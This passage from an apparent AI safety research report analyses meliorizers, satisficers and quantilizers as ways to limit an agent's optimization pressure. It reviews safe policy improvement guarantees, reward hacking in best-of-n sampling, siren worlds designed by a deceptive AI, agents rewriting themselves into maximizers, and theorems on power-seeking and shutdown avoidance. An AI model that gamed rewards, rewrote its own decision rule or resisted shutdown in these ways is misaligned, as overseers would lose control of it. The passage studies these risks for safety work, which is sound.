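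In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed that the proof relied on a false assumption. It required the average uncertainty at the next step to be less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.95, that limit is about 1.05 times. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If an action leads equally often to two states, 100 examples of the action give about 50 of each state, so the uncertainty there is √2, or 1.41, times as large, which is above the limit. They also checked randomly generated problems and found none in which the assumption held throughout when the discount factor was above 0.6.

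The corrected method also requires the new policy's actions in every state to be, on average, at least as good as the default's, according to estimates of how well each action works when the default takes over afterwards. This version has a valid proof and performed almost as well as the original.

SPIBB's own proof remained valid, but its guarantee requires enormous amounts of data. In Scholl and colleagues' test problem, a boat had to stay close to a waterfall without going over, with 25 positions and five actions. Returns ranged from 0 to 80, and the default earned 29.5. Limiting the possible loss to 8 with 95% confidence required an N of about 1.83 million. When they tuned SPIBB for performance on the same problem, they set N to 7. With that value, the same formula allows a loss of about 4,000 before subtracting any estimated gain, which is 50 times the highest possible return.

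The corrected budget method could give a useful bound with less data. With the possible loss again limited to 8 and a million steps of data, the worst 1% of its 10,000 runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper measure of uncertainty. The best possible policy earned 43.1. No run violated its bound, which suggests that the bounds are much looser than necessary.

The original paper on high-confidence policy improvement also needed a correction. It stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds of improvement was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, changed this limit to kδ. With a δ of 5%, the corrected limit is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, which guarantees nothing. The correction did not affect the guarantee for a single round.

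### Getting by with less data

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) reduced the amount of data that SPIBB needs in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. The same unknown probability often applies in many situations, so their algorithm pools examples from all of them. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. They also removed actions that could not be part of the best policy, whatever the unknown probabilities were. In tests with 1,024 runs per setting, these techniques cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 on some problems.

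Pooling requires the designers to know which probabilities are equal, and one bad estimate affects every situation that shares it. In some runs, this made the new policy do worse than the default. The losses stayed within the allowed ζ, but ζ was very large, at about 2,895 in a simulated taxi problem. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, it was about 41 when N was 200 and 19 when N was 1,000. Engelen and colleagues note that researchers usually set N by hand, because the value the theory requires would take too much data.

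Larger problems are harder still. *Deep SPI* (2025) argues that bounds covering every action in every state are usually impossible to compute in complex settings, so it uses learned world models instead, which again raises the question of whether the world model is accurate enough. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies Thomas and colleagues' approach to buses that can leave their fixed routes. It trains a neural network to approximate the lower confidence bound, so the guarantee also depends on how good the approximation is.

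In experiments, these methods rarely do much worse than the default. But the guarantees researchers can prove with realistic amounts of data often allow losses far larger than those they observe.

### What the guarantee offers a rule that stops early

Most of these methods test whether a policy beats the default, as a meliorizer does, but they don't stop at the first one that passes. High-confidence policy improvement searches for the best candidate that is predicted to pass, and SPIBB searches for the best policy that its restrictions allow. Conservative policy iteration is closer to a repeated meliorizer, since it accepts any proposal with a large enough advantage. But its proposer searches for the largest advantage it can find, and the process repeats until there is little left to gain.

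A recent method for language models also looks for the best option that passes the test. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a scoring system picks one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) compares several values of N with the default of a single answer. The method picks the value with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement, and keeps the default if no bound is positive. As the amount of data grows, its choice approaches the best of these values. The guarantee of no harm also holds only as the amount of data grows, so it may fail with limited data.

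The guarantees don't require the agent to maximize. Thomas and colleagues' test is valid however the candidate was found, so an agent could submit the first promising policy instead of the best one. In conservative policy iteration, any proposal with a positive advantage A yields the gain of A²/8R. An agent that accepted modest proposals would lose only the assurance of ending up close to the best policy. SPIBB's bound should also cover any policy that copies the default where data are scarce, as long as the formula uses that policy's estimated gain.

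Stopping early may even help a candidate pass. Thomas and colleagues found that with little data, their search tended to pick policies that looked exceptional on the training set but failed the test. Limiting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one cut the number of trajectories needed on the Mountain Car problem from 900 to 400. Taking the first modest improvement might also reduce this overfitting, though they didn't test that.

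However, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm stops after one failed test, and its error rate of δ covers only that test, so the rate doesn't apply to a meliorizer that keeps searching after a failure. Passing the test also doesn't show that a policy is moderate, as with plan E in the five-plan example.

### Harms that the test misses

Like a proof, the test misses harms that the reward omits, however much data it uses. If an advertising system earns a reward for every click, more data will only confirm that misleading people into clicking increases the reward. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes the related criticism that safety in SPIBB means approximate improvement over a default that the designers assume to be safe. A Seldonian algorithm can test for other harms, but only those that someone has thought of and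 can measure.

Relying on data gives some protection against strange plans that a formal proof doesn't. If the default never takes an action, what that action would achieve adds nothing to a new policy's value as estimated by importance sampling, and SPIBB leaves the action's probability at zero. A plan like E would have trouble passing if it used actions the default had never tried. It could still pass if it used familiar actions in a harmful combination, or much more often than before.

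Using an action more often can also change the conditions under which the agent collected its data. If doctors give an antibiotic to one patient in ten, their records may show that it works well, but not how quickly bacteria would become resistant if every patient received it. Conditions may also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is then only approximate, and they note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. But results may take years to arrive in crop management and clinical trials, which are among Laroche and colleagues' examples. The 95% confidence level covers bad luck in sampling, not changes in conditions, and more data from the same period won't show whether conditions have changed since.

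Like the proofs, these guarantees are only about averages, so they allow rare disasters. Suppose the default always returns 0.5. A new policy returns 0.6, except that one run in 1,000 is a disaster that scores 0. Its average is 0.5994, so it should pass a test for improvement over the default, but it will cause about ten disasters over 10,000 runs.

The designers could give disasters a much lower score, but the test would then need far more data. If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as the whole ordinary range of returns, rescaling all returns to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks a gain of 0.1 to about 0.0001. In Thomas and colleagues' formula, with δ at 5% and c at its minimum of 1, the last term alone exceeds that gain until the test set has about 86,000 trajectories. Without the rescaling, the gain stays at 0.1 and the number is 87.

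Good results for the worst 1% of runs don't rule out rare disasters either. Each run in the SPIBB experiments trains one policy and scores it by its average return, so the worst 1% are the policies with the lowest averages. A policy with a high average may still occasionally lead to disaster.

Galesloot and colleagues address this problem with a shield, which removes dangerous actions before SPIBB looks for improvements. The designers list the unsafe states. The algorithm uses the data to work out a range for each unknown probability, then removes any action whose worst-case risk of leading to an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. It applies the same restriction to the default. Over 1,000 runs on each of four problems, shielded policies did better than unshielded ones when data were scarce, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest problem, a version of Pac-Man with about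 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run for every amount of data.

The shield needs a list of unsafe states and knowledge of which state can follow which. Its threshold also allows considerable risk (20% in three of the four problems). The shield limits only the risk ahead, so an agent that survives a 20% risk in one state may take another in the next.

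## The case that stopping early avoids extreme plans

Plan E in the five-plan example can pass both a proof and a statistical test, because the utility function omits its side effect. People who favor stopping early accept that nobody is likely to write a complete utility function. They argue that an incomplete one causes most of its harm when an agent searches hard for the highest possible score, because the highest-scoring plans are the most likely to conflict with what the function's makers want. An agent that settles for an ordinary improvement should then avoid most plans like E without having to recognize them.

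Engineers sometimes aim for a threshold instead of a maximum for a similar reason. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) gives a poorly defined objective as one reason to do so.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong made the argument about search in 2014 with a thought experiment. A superintelligent AI with hidden evil aims designs future worlds, and people inspect the designs and choose one. The AI must then create exactly the world it showed them, so it can do harm only through the design. It will offer a siren world, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but conceals terrible suffering. A whole future is far more complicated than any set of inspection criteria, so the AI has plenty of room to hide the suffering.

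The evil AI is only there to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, an exhaustive search through all possible worlds will find them even though nobody designed them. Armstrong also described marketing worlds, which contain no hidden malice but score highly because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors. A truly good world is unlikely to score as highly, because its inhabitants don't devote their lives to advertising their happiness. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, because an exhaustive search will then find the worlds that do best on all the checks together.

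Armstrong's remedy was to search less. People could choose at random among the worlds they find acceptable, or look at a limited number of random worlds and take the best. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world instead, and Armstrong agreed this was better. A satisficer does this, and so does a meliorizer if "acceptable" means better than the default.

In the discussion, Armstrong supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Someone who takes the first world that passes inspection then has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of picking a siren or marketing world. Taking the best of 10¹⁰² worlds raises that chance to about 1 in 10¹⁸. But someone who takes the best of 10¹²¹ is almost certain to pick one, because the sample will contain about ten and they outrank everything else.

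Another commenter pointed out that a high score doesn't by itself make a world worse than other acceptable worlds. If scores and true value were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the top-scoring one would on average be as good as one picked at random. The argument also requires the premise that worlds which exploit errors in the criteria are concentrated among the highest-scoring worlds. Armstrong's reason for believing this was that a world built to seem good will outscore one built to be good.

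### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave an exact rule for limited search in a 2016 paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests using the actions a person might take as the base distribution, weighted by how likely each one is. If people would hardly ever try to reduce cancer deaths by spreading another fatal disease, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, even if its utility function scores that plan highly.

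Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition. If D(a) is the probability of plan a in the base distribution, a quantilizer picks each plan in the top fraction with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q

and never picks the others. (A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) When q is 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the plans that the base distribution contains.

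A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. So if a plan's hidden cost can't be negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, which is 10 times for a q of 0.1 and 100 times for a q of 0.01. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on expected cost achieves a higher expected utility.

This guarantee has an advantage over proofs and statistical tests of improvement because the designers don't have to know what the harm is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and adds that this can make a class of actions safe even if nobody trusts any particular action in it.

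MIRI also applied the idea to the objection that satisficers might reach their target by building a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely do that if such plans are rare in its base distribution.

### A meliorizer with random proposals

A meliorizer can also be a quantilizer. The argument below, including the part about search limits, was derived from the definitions for this report and is not a published result.

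Suppose that the proposer draws each plan independently from the base distribution and the verifier makes no mistakes. The acceptance share p is the probability that a single draw beats the default. For the agent to accept plan a on draw k, the first k − 1 draws must fail and the next must be a. If a beats the default, the probability of this is

(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × D(a)

Adding this up over all k gives D(a)/p. Plans that don't beat the default have probability 0. The plans that do beat it are exactly the top fraction p of the base distribution, so the agent is a quantilizer with q = p. In the five-plan example, p is 4/5 when all five plans are equally likely, so Plan E gets probability (1/5)/(4/5) = 1/4, as before.

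Taylor's limit on cost then carries over. For any cost that can't be negative,

expected cost of the accepted plan ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / p

Suppose one plan in a million in the base distribution leads to disaster. If a tenth of all plans beat the default, the accepted plan has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to disaster. If only one plan in 1,000 beats the default, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000.

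A designer chooses q directly, but p depends on how good the default is compared with the base distribution. A better default makes p smaller and the guarantee weaker. The same rule may also make the agent mild at one task and extreme at another, because improvements are harder to find in the second.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) came close to this result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied an agent that can stay in any state but sees a false reward in a few corrupt states. Their agent, which they call a quantilizer, picks at random among all states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. They also assumed that high rewards are common, with at least 10% of states above 0.9, at least 1% above 0.99, and so on.

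If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968. At least 3.2% of states then qualify, so at most about one in 32 of those is corrupt. The agent's average loss compared with the best possible reward is at most about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost everything, because the corrupt state it prefers may be worth almost nothing. Raising the threshold further would increase the reward from sound states, but fewer of them would qualify, so a larger share of the qualifying states could be corrupt.

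### What a search limit changes

A real agent can't search forever. Suppose it looks at no more than n proposals and then falls back on its default. It examines fewer than n if it finds an improvement sooner, so the average number it examines is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p

The probability that the agent accepts a particular harmful plan is at most the plan's base probability times this number, which never exceeds n or 1/p. The risk from accepted plans is therefore at most n times the base risk, however small p is.

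An agent that draws n plans and carries out the best one has the same worst-case bound as the meliorizer. It can cause a disaster only if one of the n plans is disastrous, and the chance of that is at most n times the base risk. For both agents, the bound is the base risk multiplied by the average number of plans the agent examines. The meliorizer has an advantage only when it stops well before its limit.

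With a base risk of one in a million, the bounds compare as follows.

| Acceptance share p | Search limit n | Chance of finding an improvement | Meliorizer's risk, at most | Best of n's risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | over 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 333 |

Stopping early cuts the bound by a factor of ten when improvements are common, but with a limit of 100 it makes almost no difference when they are rare, because the meliorizer usually looks at all 100 plans anyway. The second row also looks safer than it is, because more than nine times out of ten the agent finds nothing better and keeps its default. When it does accept a plan, the risk may still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

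In the last row, the limit is just high enough to give a 95% chance of finding an improvement, and the meliorizer's bound is about a third of the other agent's. The ratio is about the same for any small p if the designers choose n this way. Most of the benefit of limited search then comes from choosing a low limit, which designers can also do for an agent that takes the best plan it finds.

The two agents are also vulnerable to different plans. An agent that takes the best of n plans is most dangerous when harmful plans have the highest scores, as siren worlds do. If the harmful plans score only slightly above the default, this agent will usually choose a higher-scoring plan instead, while the meliorizer may accept the first harmful plan it sees. Stopping early therefore protects an agent only if the harm is concentrated among the highest-scoring plans.

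All these bounds assume independent random proposals, so they don't apply to a proposer that looks for strong plans and offers those first. In a repeated meliorizer, p also shrinks each time a better plan becomes the default.

### Finding a safe base distribution

A quantilizer multiplies the risk in its base distribution, so the base risk has to be small. The LessWrong reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe human behavior.

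*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers an agent that uses a language model trained on human writing. The model could write many plans in the style of a good and capable person, and the agent would carry out one of the best. The safety of this approach depends on how the model represents a good person, which may include people who mean well but cause harm. Keeping only the best plans also favors unusual imitated authors, which might include a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant scientist. The post concludes that a quantilizer loses as much safety through selection as it gains in ability.

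How designers count plans also matters. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may have many ways to reach the same corrupt state, so if it picks at random among high-scoring policies, most of them may lead there. They therefore propose a more general quantilizer that groups policies by the states that provide their reward, but it needs so much data and computation that they offer it for theoretical purposes only.

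Hidden benefits can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose half the plans in the base distribution do 5 units of good that the utility function ignores, and the other half do 5 units of harm. The hidden effects average zero, but if the harmful plans score higher, a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 will choose only harmful ones. Carey showed that quantilizers still have the best worst-case guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit, though raising that limit weakens the guarantee. With no limit on either benefits or harms, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. If harms are limited and benefits are not, either imitating or maximizing gives the best guarantee.

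Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned. Maximizers got high scores in all three games but played badly, and the quantilizers played better. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game in which the theory provided a guarantee. The quantilizers there were neural networks trained on a few hundred recordings, so they only approximated the rule that the theory covers.

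### Aiming for a fixed amount

SatisfIA, a project by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, avoids maximizing in a different way, by designing agents that have an aspiration instead of a utility function. In the simplest version, the agent acts so that the expected total of some quantity equals a target. If the target is 25, a satisficer would accept plan E, worth 100, but an aspiration-based agent counts exceeding the target as missing it. It could choose plan D, worth 30, two-thirds of the time and plan C, worth 15, the rest of the time, for an expected total of 25.

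The agent plans one step at a time.

1. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals that its later choices could produce.
2. It picks two actions, one that aims at or below the target and one that aims at or above it. It then chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
3. When it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range now available, and repeats the process.

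In one of the project's examples, an agent goes to buy apples. If it takes public transport, it reaches the market two times in three and otherwise comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three, so the trip yields between 2 and 4 apples on average. Suppose the agent aims for an average of 3, halfway between them. If it reaches the market, its new target is 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, so it buys one pack or two with equal probability. Counting the trips that fail, it averages 3 apples.

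Heitzig and colleagues prove that if the world model is correct, the agent can meet any target between the lowest and highest possible totals. But it meets the target on average, so individual outcomes can still be extreme. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average. In the five-plan example, choosing E 18% of the time and A otherwise also averages about 25.

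The agent therefore needs another reason to prefer the mild mixture. Usually only one or a few policies maximize a quantity, but many reach a middling target, so the designers can use other criteria to choose among those. SatisfIA proposes general criteria, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings and how unfamiliar its behavior is. In a meliorizer, the proposer makes that choice. The theorem limits only the average total, not the harm, so the design's safety depends on how well the criteria work.

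### Best-of-n sampling against a flawed reward model

Researchers can use language models to test whether a measure goes wrong at high scores. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model scores n answers to pick one. It is usually trained to predict which answers people prefer. Researchers can compare its scores with a better measure of quality as n grows.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As n increased, accuracy first rose above that of a single answer and then fell, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), researchers in 2023 had already described this pattern as common. The likely reason, given in the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that a larger n makes it easier to find answers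 that exploit the reward model's errors. These results support the premise on which Armstrong's argument depends.

Suppose that answers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each answer's true value equals its score, except that the highest-scoring 0.1% of answers are worthless. A meliorizer keeps drawing answers until one scores higher than its default.

| Rule | Average true value |
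|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.50 |
| Best of 10 | 0.90 |
| Best of 30 | 0.94 |
| Best of 100 | 0.89 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.37 |
| First answer better than a default of 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First answer better than a default of 0.9 | 0.94 |
| First answer better than a default of 0.99 | 0.90 |

With a default of 0.5 or 0.9, the meliorizer improves on its default and cannot fall toward 0.37, however much computing power it has. But with a default of 0.99, it ends up with 0.90, which is worse than not searching, because only 1% of answers beat that default and a tenth of those are worthless. In this example, searching makes the result worse once the default is above about 0.955.

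Huang and colleagues also designed a method that doesn't get worse as n grows. It uses rejection sampling, which draws answers and accepts or rejects them with probabilities that depend on their scores. A meliorizer with random proposals is a simple form of rejection sampling that accepts every answer that beats the default and rejects the rest. In the GSM8K experiment, their method's scores stopped rising beyond a certain n, and its accuracy didn't fall. The n at which scores level off depends on a parameter that limits how far the method may depart from the model's ordinary answers. For a meliorizer, it depends on the default.

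Huang and colleagues proved, though, that no method can fully make up for a poor reward model. Suppose the reward model's typical error is 0.1, and an ideal policy makes its answers 16 times as likely, on average, as the language model does. Then, in the worst case, any method loses at least 0.1 compared with that policy.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the fall in quality as a winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model has overrated. They proved that, under common assumptions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise and then fall, but it can't recover after that. In some cases it falls from the start, so even mild selection does harm.

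This makes the best n fairly easy to find with the right data. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the turning point, but it needs examples with both the reward model's scores and the true scores. A meliorizer can decide when to stop without those examples, but it can't tell whether its default is already past the point where selection helps.

Best-of-n sampling looks better when judged by win rate, which is how often people would prefer the chosen answer in a comparison with another. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved that best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure, and that some earlier alternatives are not. Block also worked on the 2025 paper, so the conclusions differ because the objectives differ, not because the experiments are in dispute. A catastrophic answer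 counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse answer, so win rate is a poor measure of protection against rare disasters.

Other researchers have tried thresholds and early stopping directly. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes requiring a minimum score on secondary goals such as harmlessness, because people often find any answer above a certain level acceptable. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, stop sampling once a statistical test shows that one final answer accounts for more than half of what the model would produce. However long sampling lasts, the probability of certifying an answer that falls short of this stays below a limit the user chooses. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives they tested and used much less computation. It stops at the model's most common answer rather than the first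 one that beats a default, so an unusual answer with a high score can't end the search.

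## The case that the rule does not make a capable agent safe

Stopping early makes an agent safer only while the agent keeps the rule that makes it stop. An agent that can rewrite its own program or build other agents might become a maximizer or build one. Even an agent that keeps its rule may tend to stay switched on and keep many options open, whatever goal its designers give it. The best-known versions of both arguments are about satisficers, but both are also relevant to meliorizers.

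### An easy way to meet a target

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong imagined a satisficer that values each paperclip at 1 and has a target of 9. Being 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips is enough to meet the target. Suppose it has a complicated strategy for doing so. If it can rewrite itself, it also has the simpler option of becoming a maximiser.

1. It turns itself into a maximizer with the same utility function.
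2. The maximizer carries out the satisficer's strategy, or a better one if it finds one.
3. The expected utility is at least as high as before, so the rewrite also meets the target.

In general, then,

EU(become a maximizer) ≥ EU(stay a satisficer)

Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers, unless designers can rule out every way a satisficer could become or create a maximizer. Forbidding the agent to change its own code wouldn't be enough, because it could build a separate maximizer instead.

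Armstrong mentions that the inequality can fail if other agents punish maximizers. It also depends on the new agent being able to do the calculations that maximizing requires, and Simon doubted that any real agent could do them. An agent that only approximates maximizing might do worse than the satisficer it replaced.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to make the change. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, because they meet her target. Her expected totals are

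as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

as a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximizer meets the target, so Sally rewrites herself before the toss.

The example works only if the target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is, and with a target of 9.5, she would turn down the nine paperclips anyway.

Another commenter pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she followed updateless decision theory, because she would choose a strategy for the whole game in advance and turn down the first prize. Armstrong took this as further support for his argument, since Sally would then already behave like a maximizer. But she would behave that way only because no other strategy meets her target. If her target were 8.5, accepting the first prize would also meet it.

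Others objected that an agent satisfied with nine paperclips should get no utility from a tenth. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximizer with a limited utility function and might obsessively count its paperclips to be surer it has enough. The two designs also treat gambles differently. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields ten paperclips on average, so it meets the satisficer's target even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The agent with limited utility values the same gamble at close to zero.

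### Permission to change and a reason to change

Outside cases like the game show, the agent may also meet the target by staying a satisficer. If so, the argument shows only that it may become a maximizer.

Armstrong later shifted his emphasis, writing in 2015 that the real problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined. Nobody has specified what it means for such an agent to do the "minimum" required, as people imagine it will. If an agent can meet its target by pressing a button once, it could simply do so, but it could also turn itself into a maximizer, or send out a machine to remake the universe and then press the button. Each plan meets the target, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another.

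The proposer, or whatever breaks ties, then determines the choice. A proposer that rarely suggests rewriting the agent makes the change unlikely, but small chances add up if the agent rewrites itself often and maximizers never change back. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of producing a maximizer, the chance that the agent has become one after 100 rewrites is 63%.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that a maximizer whose first policy is optimal will keep acting optimally after it modifies itself, provided it foresees how each change would affect its later actions and judges the results by its current utility function. A maximizer that instead judges the future by the utility function it will have at that time has an incentive to adopt one that rates every situation as perfect. One that ignores the effect on its later actions is indifferent to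 rewriting itself, so it may adopt a bad policy.

### Meliorizers and reflective stability

A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it can approve a successor that follows the same rule. As Arbital points out, such a rule may still not be reflectively stable, because the agent might choose to replace it. Meliorizing is consistent, although an agent that accepts only proofs first has to get around the Löbian obstacle. But meliorizing doesn't seem to be stable, because becoming a maximizer may have higher expected utility than staying a meliorizer, and the rewrite would then pass the meliorizer's own test.

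Sally's game show illustrates the difference between a meliorizer and a satisficer. Suppose Sally is a meliorizer who takes the first prize that is better than nothing, and her default before the toss is to play that way. The default is worth 8.5 and becoming a maximizer is worth 9, so the change is acceptable to her, because a meliorizer counts any gain over its default as an improvement. A satisficer with a target of 8.5 would have no need to change.

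A meliorizer also has a protection that a satisficer lacks, because it can accept becoming a maximizer only if a maximizer would do better than its default. A satisficer can accept the change even when its current strategy is already the best one. The plan "stay as I am, but turn down the first prize" is also worth 9. If Sally finds that plan first and makes it her new default, becoming a maximizer is no longer an improvement, so she rejects it.

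Arbital also warns that even a satisficer that rarely rewrites itself may create parts that don't follow its rule, either inside itself or in the world around it. The same could happen if a meliorizer accepts a plan to build a tool and the tool turns out to be a maximizer.

### Agents that have a reason not to maximize

*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), also by Armstrong, explains why a satisficer can end up maximizing. A maximizer chooses plan p over plan q only if p has a higher expected utility. p therefore meets any target that q meets, so a satisficer may always choose as a maximizer would. The same is true of a meliorizer, since p beats any default that q beats. To rule out maximizing, an agent must sometimes reject a plan because its expected utility is too high.

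Armstrong described an agent that wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. It has actions worth 0, 5 and 10, but it will lose one of them at random before it chooses. A maximizer would take the 10 if it could and otherwise the 5, for an average of

(10 + 10 + 5)/3 ≈ 8.3

This is outside the range, so the agent has a reason not to become a maximizer. It could instead take the 5 whenever it is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10, which averages 5.

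The agent may still rewrite itself into a different kind of agent. Suppose its actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. It may be left with only the actions worth 0 and 4, neither of which is in its target range. This possibility gives it a reason to commit in advance to choices that produce a suitable average over all the cases. Armstrong also conceded that this agent, like SatisfIA's, can reach the right average by mixing an extreme plan with a useless one.

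### A theorem about rules that can serve many goals

An agent that never rewrites itself may still behave in ways that worry its designers. Turner and Tadepalli proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that many decision rules favor options that keep more outcomes within reach. In their main example, from the video game *Pac-Man*, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple.

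Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each of the six possible orders is a different utility function. A maximizer chooses the outcome worth 10. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that reach its target. With a target of 3, it is equally likely to choose the outcome worth 10 or the one worth 5.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer's chance of choosing death | Satisficer's chance of choosing death |
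|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

Of the six orders, the maximizer favors survival in four and death in two. The satisficer favors survival in two and death in none, and is evenly split in the other four. The caption of Turner and Tadepalli's table gives the share of orders that strictly favor survival as two thirds under every rule, but it is one third for the satisficer. Averaged over all the orders, both agents choose death a third of the time, because death is one of three outcomes.

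The property behind the theorem is called retargetability. Suppose that a utility function makes a rule favor death. If death swaps utilities with the cherry, the rule favors survival or at least stops favoring death, and the same happens if death swaps with the apple. A rule is n-retargetable from death to survival if every utility function that makes it favor death has n rearrangements that make it favor survival, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different functions. Then, within any set of rearranged utility functions,

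number favoring survival ≥ n × number favoring death

For the maximizer, n is 2 and the numbers are 4 and 2. The satisficer meets the condition trivially because it never favors death.

The result covers any rule whose choices depend only on expected utilities, as long as the larger set of options contains n relabeled copies of the smaller one. It applies to agents that minimize utility, agents that take the best of several random draws, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. If survival leads to 1,000 outcomes and death to one, at least 1,000 times as many arrangements of utilities favor survival as favor death.

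The theorem is about choosing outcomes, not individual moves. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference by contrasting turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. An agent that moves at random in *Pac-Man* will probably die soon, but one that picks a random ending and plays toward it usually has to stay alive.

Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to seek power to grow with ability. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward could direct it to the others. An algorithm that explores well can reach many rooms, and most arrangements of the rewards then favor leaving the first. They suggest that sufficiently capable agents will tend to seek power over people for the same reason. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove this and doesn't apply to rules that can't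 be retargeted, such as always choosing the same option.

### Does the theorem cover meliorizers?

Turner and Tadepalli don't discuss meliorizers. The analysis here is this report's own, based on their definitions.

A meliorizer's choice depends on its default plan and the order in which it considers the others, as well as on expected utilities. The general result about retargetability therefore doesn't apply automatically, but some meliorizers are still retargetable. Suppose the default is to shut down, and two other outcomes, X and Y, require the agent to keep running. If the agent searches until it finds an improvement or runs out of options, it shuts down only when shutdown has the highest utility. It keeps running under four of the six possible utility rankings of the three outcomes, exactly when a maximizer would. Stopping at the first improvement may give it a less valuable outcome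 than a maximizer would choose, but doesn't make it more likely to shut down.

The tendency is stronger with more outcomes. If 99 outcomes require the agent to keep running, shutdown has the highest utility in only 1% of the possible rankings of the outcomes. A low search limit would help, since an agent that examines only three of those 99 outcomes shuts down in a quarter of the rankings. The benefit comes from the limit and not from taking the first improvement, because an agent that took the best of the three would shut down just as often.

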